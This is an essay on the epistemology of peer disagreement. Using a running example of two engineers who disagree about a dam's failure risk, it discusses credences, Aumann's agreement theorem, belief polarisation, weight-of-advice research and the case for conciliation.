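# Disagreement among experts, and whether high stakes should change how they respond to it

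## What it means for experts to disagree as equals

The epistemology of disagreement is the philosophical study of what people should believe when they learn that someone apparently as able and well informed as they are has reached a different conclusion. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, classes it as a recent branch of social epistemology, which is the study of how people gain knowledge from and alongside one another. The question matters in practice when experts disagree, because the people who rely on them still have to act. Doctors disagree over diagnoses and economists over austerity, sometimes after years of hearing each other's arguments.

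Philosophers usually begin with a smaller case than a dispute between experts. The best-known example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to tip 20% and split the cost evenly. One of them does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each person owes $43. Another does it in her head and becomes just as confident that each owes $45. The two have done this many times. They usually get the same answer, and when they don't, each is right equally often. Neither is unusually tired tonight, neither has drunk noticeably more wine or coffee, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual. Christensen thinks the first friend should now regard $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

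Whether or not one accepts that verdict, the case is simple. It has one right answer, a calculator would supply it in seconds, and a mistake costs a couple of dollars. In a harder case, two equally qualified engineers study the same inspection reports, instrument readings and design drawings for an old dam above a town. One puts the chance that the dam will fail this year at 20%, the other at 0.1%, a 200-fold difference. A calculator can't settle their disagreement, because each engineer had to judge how closely this dam resembles dams that failed and how far to trust a gauge that has been drifting.

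Christensen describes a case that partly resembles the engineers'. Two meteorologists with the same training study the same weather data, using models that require judgements of similarity as well as calculation. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain tomorrow, the other at 45%. They can at least compare their records, for instance by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability a forecaster announced and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). The engineers have no comparable records because dams rarely fail. If this dam stands for the year, that won't discredit either of them, because even the more worried engineer thought that outcome four times as likely as a failure.

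### Credence, belief and evidence

The engineers' figures are credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. One engineer has a credence of 0.2 that the dam will fail this year, and the other has a credence of 0.001. To believe a claim outright, by contrast, is to treat it as settled. The alternatives to outright belief are to disbelieve the claim or to suspend judgement.

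Whether the two engineers disagree can depend on whether we compare their outright beliefs or their credences. Presumably the second engineer believes outright that the dam will hold, while the first suspends judgement. Ferrari and Pedersen, in *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, count people as disagreeing in their outright attitudes only when one believes a claim and the other disbelieves it, so by their test the engineers don't disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also counts belief against suspended judgement, as well as any difference in credence. Credences are plainly more useful for questions about risk, since both engineers think the dam will probably hold and disagree only about how probable that is.

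Nobody has an uncontroversial rule for turning one attitude into the other. Lotteries are a problem for any fixed threshold, such as a credence of 0.99. Someone with one ticket in a million has a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose, yet many philosophers would say that she shouldn't treat the matter as settled before the draw. Similarly, the second engineer's 99.9% confidence that the dam will hold may not justify treating that question as settled.

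Credences also make it clear what a compromise would change. A diner who moves towards his friend's view becomes less sure of $43 and more sure of $45. He doesn't start to believe in $44, an answer that neither of them got.

Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true. For the dam, it includes seepage measurements, core samples, and the history of similar structures. Philosophers disagree about what else counts. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, describes a narrow conception on which evidence consists of arguments that one could put to a doubter without assuming the point at issue. Wider conceptions also admit perceptual experiences and intuitions. An experienced inspector's sense that a crack looks wrong counts as evidence only on a wider conception, and she can describe it to a colleague but can't share the experience itself.

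Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has judged their evidence. Christensen gives the example of a doctor who works out a patient's dosage, then learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that makes 99% of those who take it get such tasks wrong. This tells her something about her own reasoning but nothing new about the patient. An engineer who hears that an equally able colleague got 0.1% from the same file is in a somewhat similar position. The colleague's figure suggests that one of them has misread the measurements they have, though it adds no new measurement of the dam.

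### Who counts as a peer

"Equally able" can mean two things. On the strict reading, which King takes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, two people are epistemic peers on a question only if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments and equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased. Catherine Elgin, whom King also quotes, also requires the same training and background assumptions.

In the ordinary sense, an epistemic peer is someone who, before the dispute, is as likely as oneself to be right about the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the things that feed into that likelihood, among them ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distraction and bias, and allows a weakness in one to cancel a strength in another. An engineer with thirty years of site visits and a colleague with a better grasp of statistics might come out level without resembling each other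 much. ("Right" needs a little stretching when the answers are probabilities. It then means something like accuracy over many forecasts, which is what the Brier score measures.)

Someone can consider another person her equal before a dispute without thinking they would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed. Suppose she is very confident that the climate is warming and thinks that her friend Taylor is as likely as she is to judge the matter correctly. If asked what she would think if Taylor denied it, she may answer that Taylor would be 95% likely to be the one in error. By contrast, two students, Janice and Danny, know that when their answers to maths problems have differed, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither 20%. Danny regards Janice as his equal even when he supposes that they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her his "conditional peer",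 which Taylor is not. The engineers respected each other equally before they compared figures, but it is much less obvious whether the first would have said in advance, "If my colleague comes out at 0.1%, she is as likely to be right as I am."

King objects to the whole discussion on the grounds that strict peers hardly exist. He is responding to an argument for scepticism that runs roughly as follows. Anyone who disagrees with an acknowledged peer must suspend judgement; people often disagree with acknowledged peers about the things they care about most; so they must often suspend judgement about those things. Most critics dispute the first premise, but King disputes the second. Two people are in an acknowledged peer disagreement only if they really disagree, have the same relevant evidence, are equally disposed to respond to it well, and have good reason to think that they meet all these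 conditions.

To show how hard it is for two experts to have the same evidence, King imagines two philosophers, modelled on Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis, who disagree about whether free will requires that the past does not fix the future. They read the same books and articles, go to the same conferences, and log their hours of reading and thinking until the logs match. Hardly anyone does this. Even these two may have different intuitions, and on broader conceptions of evidence, that means they have different evidence. Equal reliability is no easier to establish, because the most direct check is to compare track records, which are often hard to get. King allows that novices with very little evidence between them might qualify as equals, but he doubts that many people do on questions of even moderate complexity.

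If peers don't have to match exactly, they become common, but their disagreement becomes less troubling. King anticipates this looser standard and gives the example of two detectives, Holmes and Mason, who share every piece of evidence except one, a clue only Holmes has that proves the defendant guilty. The two might count as peers under the looser standard, yet Holmes can surely go on believing the defendant is guilty when Mason denies it.

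This argument works against a standard that overlooks small differences in evidence, but it doesn't seem to me to affect the ordinary notion of a peer. Missing a clue that decides the case makes Mason less likely to be right, even if the clue is a small part of the file. If Holmes knows that only he has the clue, he doesn't regard Mason as a peer in the ordinary sense.

Exact equality also matters little. Christensen points out that if two people run similar polls with conflicting results, and one sample is a little smaller, the smaller poll should still count for a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses body weight as an example. Almost no two people weigh exactly the same, but when a decision depends on weight and nobody can tell which of two people is heavier, the sensible choice is the same as if they were equal.

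King grants something close to this. Even with strict peers set aside, he says, it is unclear in many disputes which side has the better evidence or judgement, and a person with no reason to think herself better placed may struggle to defend her belief. Machuca (2024) adds that people in real disputes have limited or inaccurate information about their own standing as well as their opponents'. The dam engineers are in this situation. They cannot show from a record of past predictions that they are equals, but they have matching qualifications, a shared file, and no independent reason to think that either is the better judge of it.

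### Disputes of other kinds

Some disputes between apparent equals arise because they use the same word in different senses. In an example from Palmira (2012), *To agree or to agree to disagree*, Syd says that the bank is big and Roger denies it, but Syd means a financial institution and Roger means the side of a river. Palmira's test for a merely verbal dispute is to replace the suspect word with what each speaker meant by it and see whether any disagreement remains. In the engineers' dispute, the word to test would be "failure". If the first engineer means any fault that forces an emergency repair and the second means a breach that floods the town, they may well agree about both. Such confusions can persist even among careful people. King cites William Alston's view that philosophers had long argued past one another about "epistemic justification" because they used the term for several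 different properties.

Other disputes come from unequal information. Christensen remembers eating bacon and eggs this morning, while his friend thinks it fairly likely that he had cereal. Nobody thinks her opinion should make him less sure. In Palmira's example, a student rejects a proof because he has overlooked a rule of derivation that his teacher knows the proof uses. Once he learns of the rule, he should accept the proof. Disputes like these call for sharing the information. An engineer who has seen last month's pressure readings should send them to the other engineer, and if their two estimates then agree, missing information explained the difference. In the dam example, the two engineers have already shared their information and still disagree.

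Differences of value are harder to isolate. Two engineers could agree that a dam has a 1% chance of failure and still disagree about draining the reservoir, because one gives more weight to the farms that depend on its water. More facts about the concrete wouldn't settle their disagreement. The literature on peers mostly covers questions that have a factual answer, or that the parties can reasonably take to have one, and leaves out matters of taste. But ordinary professional language mixes factual claims with value judgments. An engineer who says the dam "isn't safe" is making a claim about both the odds of failure and what odds a town should accept, and a colleague who objects may be disputing either.

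### Belief, action and report

Stakes are what someone stands to lose by believing or acting wrongly, and they differ depending on the direction of the error. If the town trusts the lower figure and the dam fails, people drown. The town could also trust the higher figure when the dam would have held, in which case it has evacuated homes and drained the reservoir unnecessarily. How much these losses should matter depends on which question one is asking.

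One question is what each engineer should believe. After hearing the other's figure, the first might lower her 20%, which is conciliation, or keep it, which is steadfastness. "Rational" can describe either her response to the news or her resulting opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jack, who hears a bump in the night and decides for no good reason that there is an intruder, although he has five pets that could have made the noise. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. That inference is sensible given what he already believed, but the conclusion is still silly. Similarly, an engineer might respond properly to her colleague's figure and still end up with a bad estimate because her original one was bad.

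Deciding what to do is separate from deciding what to believe. The Encyclopedia's example is a doctor, Laksha, who consults her colleagues and finds that, as far as anyone can tell, surgery and medication are equally good. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but she can't avoid choosing a treatment, since each day she spends thinking is a day the patient goes without surgery. The dam's owner has the same problem, because leaving the water level where it is while the engineers argue is already a choice. Belief alone doesn't settle the choice, since someone who thinks the dam will almost certainly hold can still want the valley cleared.

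The engineers also have to decide what to tell other people. The first could report the figure her own analysis supports or the one she holds after considering her colleague's opinion, and a reader who sees only a number won't know which it is. In a joint report, they could print 20% and 0.1% side by side, average them to about 10%, or say only that they could not agree. The town council would probably respond differently in each case.

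## Why experts go on disagreeing

The two dam engineers have shared their file and heard each other out, yet one still puts the chance of failure this year at 20% and the other at 0.1%. Disagreements like this are common among professionals, but there is a short mathematical argument that they should be surprising. If two people start from the same assumptions, reason perfectly and know each other's figures, their figures must match. Real experts never quite meet these conditions, and many explanations of their disagreements amount to identifying which condition they fail to meet.

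### The ideal case

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is someone's credence before she gets the evidence, and a posterior is her credence afterwards. The theorem assumes that both use Bayesian updating, in which each person rules out the possibilities her evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1.

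For something to be common knowledge between two people, both must know it, each must know that the other knows it, each must know that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. According to Aumann, if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, those posteriors are common knowledge between them. They may have reached their posteriors from quite different information, and they needn't share any of it.

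The proof starts with all the possibilities that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's information divides this set into parts, and she knows which part she is in. Her posterior for the event must be the same number, q₁, in every part, or it wouldn't be common knowledge, so the event has probability q₁ in the whole set. The second person's information divides the set differently, but by the same reasoning the event has probability q₂ in the whole set. Since the two share a prior, the event has only one probability there, so q₁ = q₂.

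Aumann called this mathematically trivial, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across the paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

A small example, adapted from one Aumann used to make a different point, shows how two people can reach agreement just by exchanging their credences. Someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ana and Ben each consider how likely it is to be either the 1 or the 4. Ana learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what the other can find out. The card is in fact the 1, so Ana's credence is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3.

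Ana speaks first and says 1/2. Ben learns nothing from this, because she would have said 1/2 with a high card too. He answers 1/3, which rules out the 4, since with the 4 he would have said 1. Ana already knew that the card wasn't the 4, so she repeats 1/2. Her repetition is informative, though it may look stubborn. If she had seen a high card, Ben's answer would have left only the 3, and she would now have said 0. Ben infers that the card is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2.

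| Card drawn | Ana's first figure | Ben's first figure | Ana's second figure | Ben's second figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ben moves from 1/3 all the way to Ana's 1/2, not to the midpoint of 5/12, because what he knows adds nothing to what she knows. Aumann's point was about what they believe before either speaks. With the 1 on the table, each can already work out the other's figure, and the figures still differ. But Ben can't be sure that Ana knows his figure, because if she had seen a high card, she wouldn't know whether he was at 1/3 or at 1. So they know each other's posteriors without having common knowledge of them, and the theorem doesn't apply.

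*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that exchanges like this one always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and there are only finitely many things each might have learned. It also shows that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round, when they agree.

They may also settle on a figure that leaves out some of their evidence. If Ana and Ben each see a different fair coin land and are asked for the probability that the coins match, both will say 1/2 whatever they saw. They agree at once and learn nothing, although they could have settled the question by saying how their coins landed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. Different evidence usually leads to different figures, so a single announcement reveals the evidence. If the four cards had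 been slightly unequal in probability, Ben could almost always have worked out from Ana's opening figure whether her card was low or high.

A long stand-off therefore doesn't prove that anyone is being irrational. In their later paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as nobody claims complete certainty and then meets with dissent. In one of their examples, two people both say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. A transcript of a debate would therefore hardly ever be enough to show that either side was irrational. But perfectly rational people with a common prior shouldn't need long to come close to agreement. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) cite a calculation by Scott Aaronson that after exchanging about a thousand bits, roughly the storage needed for one sentence,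 two Bayesian reasoners have less than a 10% chance of still disagreeing by more than 10%.

### Different priors and private evidence

The theorem fails without a common prior. Suppose both engineers read an inspection report and agree that it is four times as likely if the dam has a serious hidden fault as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies her odds by four. An engineer who started at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) moves to 80% (4 to 1), and one who started at 5% (1 to 19) moves to about 17% (4 to 19). Neither has made a mistake or withheld anything, and both know that they disagree because they started from different probabilities.

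More evidence would bring the two experts closer to agreement. After five independent reports of the same strength, their probabilities would be 99.9% and 98%. Differences in priors matter most where evidence is scarce, as it is for dams that seldom fail.

Private evidence can also keep experts disagreeing, as Aumann illustrated with coins. Two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads, which raises her credence that the next toss will land heads to 2/3. The other gets tails and drops to 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, they can exchange figures, work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses would also give 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, neither can tell how much evidence the other's figure is based on, and each may be inclined to give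 her own tosses more weight. The theorem still guarantees that they will agree if they keep exchanging revised figures for long enough. Experts seldom do that. They publish an estimate and perhaps respond once to a critic, so others have to guess how much experience the estimate is based on.

Some evidence may be impossible to share, like the inspector's sense that a crack looks wrong. Peter van Inwagen appealed to similar evidence to explain how he could disagree with David Lewis, who believed that infinitely many possible worlds are as real as this one. Lewis had understood every argument van Inwagen offered and remained unmoved, so van Inwagen's best guess was that he had an incommunicable insight that Lewis lacked. Elgin, in *Persistent disagreement*, also disagrees with Lewis, but she thinks it "exceedingly unlikely" that she has any insight he lacked. Her doubt seems fair, because Lewis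 could have claimed an incommunicable insight too, and nobody could have checked either claim. One can at least check the inspector's sense by counting how often the cracks that worried her turned out to be serious.

### How one report can push two people apart

Engineers who have the same priors and have read the same documents may still disagree because they trust the sources differently. Suppose two engineers each think there is a 50% chance that a dam is sound, and its owner then publishes an unscheduled report saying it is. The first engineer takes the owner to be careful. She thinks there was an 80% chance of such a report if the dam is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. For her, the report favours the dam being sound by 4 to 1, so she raises her estimate to 80%. The second thinks that owners with nothing to hide rarely publish unscheduled reports. He puts the chance of the report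 at 30% if the dam is sound and 60% if it isn't. For him, the report favours the dam being unsound by 2 to 1, so he lowers his estimate to 33%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and their estimates now differ by 47 percentage points.

If the two readers had already leaned in opposite directions, the report would have made each more confident in their own view. The trusting reader would have gone from 60% to 86%, and the suspicious reader from 40% to 25%.

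Psychologists call it belief polarisation when two people with opposing beliefs both become more confident after seeing the same data. In a classic experiment by Lord and colleagues, described in *Knowledge through social networks*, each participant read two articles about capital punishment, one apparently showing that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. The participants' views moved further apart, and many commentators took this as a sign of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp disagreed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). They used Bayesian networks, which are models of how some facts affect the probability of others, to work out when people with opposing beliefs should both strengthen them and when both should weaken them. For example, if two people read a report on whether a dam is sound, and they agree on how likely that report would be if the dam were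 sound and if it weren't, their beliefs must move in the same direction. They can rationally move apart if something else, such as the owner's honesty, affects how each should interpret the report. In earlier simulations, reported in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found that polarisation was relatively common among the models they considered.

There is some evidence that people weigh sources in roughly the way those models describe, though how often polarisation occurs in the models doesn't show how often people polarise for good reasons. In the experiments of *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants became more confident of a claim after hearing it from a reliable source and less confident after hearing it from an unreliable one. They also rated a source as more reliable when it made a claim they expected. These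 two habits can reinforce each other. An engineer who expects trouble comes to trust the colleagues who warn of it, and then gives their next warning more weight. A slight difference in initial opinion could grow into a large one, with each side relying on its own experts.

Something similar may happen with climate science. Cook and Lewandowsky, in *Rational Irrationality*, used Bayesian networks to model how people respond to evidence about global warming. According to *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment*, the same information strengthened liberals' belief in climate change and conservatives' disbelief. The conservatives could be reasoning consistently if they regarded the information as fraudulent and thought fraud would be needed only if the case for climate change was weak. Their distrust would still have been misplaced. Following Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that people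 trust the sources that deserve it.

Standard Bayesian reasoning also limits this defence of polarisation. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that such reasoning requires a person's present opinion to match her best estimate of what she will rationally think later. If a reader can predict that the owner's next report will make her more suspicious, whatever he writes in it, she should already be more suspicious. Yet people often can predict which way their opinions will drift, for example when they choose whom to work with or what to read. Dorst thinks that even predictable drift can be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to defend that view.

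### Different methods and too little evidence

The engineers might have reached their figures by different methods. Perhaps the first searched the records for dams with similar seepage and found ten, two of which failed within a year, giving 20%. Her colleague may have worked from the dam's structure instead, reasoning that it would fail only if a flood overfilled the reservoir, a spillway gate jammed and the inner core gave way. She put the chance of each at one in ten, and multiplying the three gives one in a thousand, or 0.1%.

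Both methods are respectable, but each engineer can see a flaw in the other's. Ten dams is a small sample, and they may resemble this one only superficially. Multiplying the probabilities of the three faults is correct only if the faults are independent, and one violent storm could cause all of them. If the faults always occurred together, the chance of failure would be 10%, a hundred times the colleague's figure. The engineers can therefore agree on every reading in the file and still disagree about which calculation to trust.

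Cowen and Hanson don't accept a difference in methods as a good reason for lasting disagreement, because someone's style of analysis is partly an accident of training or of what came to mind first. In their view, a person who wants the truth and doesn't know which style is most reliable should average over several, including her colleague's. They cite a proof by Hanson about reasoners with limited computing power who want their beliefs to be as close to Bayesian as possible. If two such people knowingly disagree about a matter of fact, and have made a few simple calculations, they must also disagree about some question on which private information has no bearing. Differences in private information therefore can't fully explain their disagreement.

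Averaging is sensible when nothing favours one method. It is less convincing when an engineer has found a specific fault in her colleague's calculation, such as the assumption of independence, and her colleague has no answer to it. Philosophers also disagree about whether she may then use her own judgement of that fault to give her colleague's estimate less weight, which partly determines what she should believe.

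Sometimes no method would help much, because the evidence fits more than one answer. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Elgin gives the example of two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about whether the Neanderthals have living descendants. Jack thinks they died out without any, while Jill thinks they have some today. Some of the evidence must be misleading, but there is no consensus about which part. Settling a dispute like this may require a new kind of evidence. In this case, ancient DNA eventually showed that Neanderthals interbred with the ancestors of many people now living.

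The dam example shows how long the wait can be. Suppose the 20% and the 0.1% are rival estimates of a constant yearly risk. Each year without a failure favours the lower estimate by odds of about 1.25 to 1, so ten such years would favour it by about 9 to 1. If the rival estimates were 1% and 0.1%, reaching the same odds would take almost 250 years without a failure. The engineers could weigh all the evidence that arrived in their lifetimes fairly and still not settle their disagreement.

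### Incentives, recruitment and overweighting one's own opinion

So far the engineers have only wanted to know whether the dam will fail, but people also hold opinions for other reasons. Cowen and Hanson point out that a salesman persuades better if he believes in his product, and that academics can show off their independence and intelligence by inventing and defending an original position. When they informally asked academics about trying to disagree less, many replied that it would feel dishonest or destroy their identity. These anecdotal replies show that a scholar can be attached to a disagreement for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, but not how much professional disagreement such motives cause.

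Incentives can shape expert opinion by affecting who joins a field. Imagine a thousand engineering students, of whom a hundred already think that old dams are dangerous. Half of those hundred go into dam safety, and so do 5% of the rest. The field then has fifty specialists who were worried from the beginning and forty-five who weren't, so a majority would be worried even if none of them had learned anything from the job. A count of their opinions would partly reflect their reasons for choosing the work. The majority may still be right, since the worried students may have chosen dam safety because they had noticed a real danger. But the size of the majority is weaker evidence than it appears, and two professions that recruit from different groups could disagree for decades.

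Another cause, which psychologists have measured directly, is that people give their own opinions extra weight. In the usual experiment, a participant makes a numerical estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the two estimates that the participant moves. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and ends at 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, quote 30% as the usual average and give 50% as the benchmark for people who weight the two opinions equally.

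A later and larger review, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found somewhat more movement, at least towards good advisers. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. So participants paid attention to quality, but they gave an apparently good adviser only about the weight that an equal would deserve. These figures are averages, and many people either keep their first answer or adopt the adviser's.

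Participants in these experiments mostly answer questions they have little stake in, so the figures may not apply to a specialist defending her life's work. It isn't clear in which direction the figures would be wrong. Specialists may have better reasons to trust themselves, but they also have more to lose by backing down.

*Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) builds on the theory that people give their own opinion more weight because they know more of the reasons for it than for anyone else's. Aumann's coin tossers are in this position, since each can count her own tosses but has to guess at the other's. But not seeing a colleague's reasons doesn't mean that the colleague has fewer of them. *Agreeing to Disagree Politically* (Taylor and Bosworth, 2020) traces Aumann's result to a kind of impartiality, which forbids giving evidence extra weight simply because one found it oneself. By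 that standard, some of the self-weighting in these experiments is an error, and two experts who both made it would go on disagreeing even if they had the same prior and trusted the same sources.

Experts who overrate themselves would have trouble noticing it. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that cognitive biases distort how people rate their own competence and other people's, and that they can't detect this by introspection. An engineer who decides that her colleague isn't her equal may be right, or she may be overrating herself.

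### Whether lasting disagreement is dishonest

Cowen and Hanson explain disagreement mainly by this tendency. They call a disagreement honest when the people involved respect each other's abilities and state their best estimates of the truth. They argue that most disagreements are not honest in this sense, although few of the people involved are lying.

Their argument starts from how well Aumann's result survives when they relax its assumptions. People needn't be certain that they have heard each other correctly or that the other is sincere. If each thinks there is only a small chance of such confusion, it can explain only a small gap between their estimates. With a 5% chance, for instance, a gap of several percentage points could survive, but not the engineers' gap of almost 20. (This is less reassuring for small risks than it sounds. One estimate of 5% and another of 0.1% are less than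 five points apart, and one is fifty times the other.)

People in real disputes can also usually predict which way the other person will go on disagreeing with them, which Bayesian reasoners with a common prior could not do. In Cowen and Hanson's example, John and Mary both glimpse a passing car. John says that it is six years old, and Mary, having heard him, says three. If both are reasoning well, Mary's estimate already takes account of John's, so she shouldn't be able to predict whether his next one will be above or below hers. In practice, she can usually predict that he will again say something above three. According to Cowen and Hanson, disagreement persists in the same way in laboratory experiments.

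Cowen and Hanson conclude that people's priors must differ, because people mostly believe what they say and those who learn about the theorem go on disagreeing. They doubt that anyone starts life with a separate prior for every topic, because human DNA couldn't encode so many detailed opinions. But one inherited belief would be enough to explain the disagreement. If everyone starts by assuming that they reason better than other people, they will hold on to the different opinions that accidents of mood or framing give them. Cowen and Hanson call such priors self-favouring and cite two surveys as evidence. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In the other, almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to be among the top ten leaders in their field.

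The charge of dishonesty comes from comparing what people do with what they demand of others. People criticise a judge who won't step aside from a case he has an interest in, or a manager who gives himself the important presentation. They disapprove of opinions that flatter the person who holds them, yet they hold such opinions themselves. So their disagreements are dishonest by their own standards, even if they have also deceived themselves.

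One reply is that priors may differ without anyone being at fault. Some theorists treat a prior much like a taste, so one person's can't be more rational than another's. Permissivists hold the more moderate view that a body of evidence can allow more than one rational credence. On either view, the engineers' priors about old dams might differ for reasons unrelated to self-regard. Aumann noted that the game theorist John Harsanyi had argued "eloquently" for the opposing view that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Aumann also remarked that people who respect each other do disagree heartily, which might count against Harsanyi, but he thought the evidence inconclusive because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

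Cowen and Hanson answer that someone who allows every prior must allow almost every belief, since evidence rarely settles a question completely. This is a good objection to treating priors as tastes, but a weaker one against permissivism, which can allow a few reasonable starting points and still rule out most others.

They have a better argument, based on where priors come from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that a person has no basis for thinking her resulting beliefs are more accurate than other people's unless she has some basis for thinking that the process that gave her a prior was substantially better at tracking the truth than the processes that gave them theirs. If the first engineer expects the worst of old dams only because her first supervisor did, and would have been just as confident of the opposite under a different supervisor, it is hard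 to see why she should trust that expectation over her colleague's.

This argument allows for someone who can point to a real difference in training or experience, and it doesn't apply to disagreements that come from private evidence or reasonable differences of trust. Cowen and Hanson's claim that self-favouring priors explain most disagreement needs more support than they give it. They calculate that if even one academic in ten thousand were both honest and aware of the theory, there should be about ten pairs of academics who had stopped disagreeing on topics where self-favouring opinions matter, and they report that they know of none. But they admit that this would be difficult to establish, and a pair who had quietly come to agree would be easy to miss. The surveys of professors and sociologists show that a great many experts overrate themselves, but not which of two engineers is doing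 so, and each engineer will find it easier to suspect the other.

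## Why a peer's disagreement may be a reason to change one's mind

Each dam engineer finds it easy to suspect the other of a mistake. Since the suspicion comes equally easily to both, it is poor evidence of who made one. Philosophers who favour conciliation start from this symmetry, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the dispute, one had reason to think that if the two people disagreed about such a question, each would be equally likely to be right.
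2. They do disagree, and their answers can't both be right, so at least one of them has erred.
3. Nothing independent of the dispute indicates who.
4. So one should become less confident of one's own answer.

The "if" in the first premise is important. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines two friends judging a horse race, each of whom thinks they are equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree. The argument gives someone no reason to change her mind if she already expected the other person to be wrong in a disagreement, as in the example of Taylor and the climate.

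The second premise is obvious for a restaurant bill but less so for probabilities, since two people can reason correctly from different priors and reach different estimates. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, replies that the argument is about accuracy. Even if both engineers are rational, 20% and 0.1% can't both be the most accurate estimate the file supports.

Justin also uses an example to show how far confidence should fall. Two copy-editors check the same articles against a strict style guide. They agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the remaining 10% of the time, with each right in half of those cases. Before comparing notes, each should therefore be 85% confident of her own count of mistakes. If one then turns out to have found 76 mistakes and the other 70, each should drop to 50%. If they had agreed, each could have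 risen to about 89%. The 85% already included the chance that they would disagree, so each should lower her confidence only when they actually do.

Elga argues that one should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own, which he calls the equal weight view. He argues that giving it less weight would have an absurd consequence. Suppose that one friend thinks Horse A won, the other thinks Horse B did, and the first may reasonably stay 70% confident that she is right. She has then gained some evidence that she is the better judge, merely from the disagreement. After a hundred such disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times to her friend's 30, and she could conclude that she is the better judge without checking any photograph of the finish. Even Kelly (2010), a prominent critic of the equal weight view, accepts that two such racegoers should suspend judgement.

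The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares disagreeing peers to two equally reliable thermometers in one room that read 72 and 75. It would be silly to trust the 72 just because one is holding that thermometer. People have reasons and experiences that thermometers lack, but an example from Richard Feldman suggests that this doesn't justify favoring one's own view. Two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Neither can give the other her experience, yet Feldman thinks that both should become much less sure. Both have private evidence, so the fact that one of them has it can't show that she is right.

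### The independence principle

The third premise depends on what can count as an indication of who erred. Under the independence principle, one may not use the disputed reasoning to discount a peer's opinion. The worried engineer may give less weight to her colleague's figure on learning that the colleague was up all night or skipped an appendix. She may not argue that her colleague's 0.1% is wrong because the answer is 20%, or conclude from the 0.1% that her colleague was never her equal. Christensen's stated aim was to rule out "blatantly question-begging dismissals" of other people's disagreement. Without such a rule, anyone could dismiss any peer on any subject, and the peer could use the same argument to dismiss them.

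The principle is harder to accept when the worried engineer has a specific objection, such as that her colleague multiplied the chances of three faults as if they were independent. She can raise it, and if her colleague concedes, the dispute is over. But if her colleague understands the objection and still thinks the faults are nearly independent, they disagree about that too. Under the principle, she may still use the objection to work out her own estimate, but not to decide how far to trust her colleague's. If the objection is sound, this is a real drawback, because she has to set aside the best reason anyone has for preferring her estimate.

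Critics argue the point with extreme cases. In Justin's version, an editor called Rory mentions an article she has read about the Black Death. Her colleague Max, whom she considers her equal in general historical knowledge, replies that the Black Death never happened. Surely this shouldn't make her much less confident that it did. But her obvious reason for dismissing him is her evidence for the plague, which is the evidence in dispute.

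Christensen answers that Rory has other reasons to discount what Max said. When two competent people differ over a sum, the most likely explanation is an ordinary slip, which either could have made. But an ordinary slip hardly ever leads someone to deny that the Black Death happened. Max is more likely to be joking, drugged or paying off a bet, and Rory can tell that none of these is true of her. She needn't rely on her beliefs about the fourteenth century. The philosopher Errol Lord objects that this is beside the point, because Rory should also be allowed to use her overwhelming evidence.

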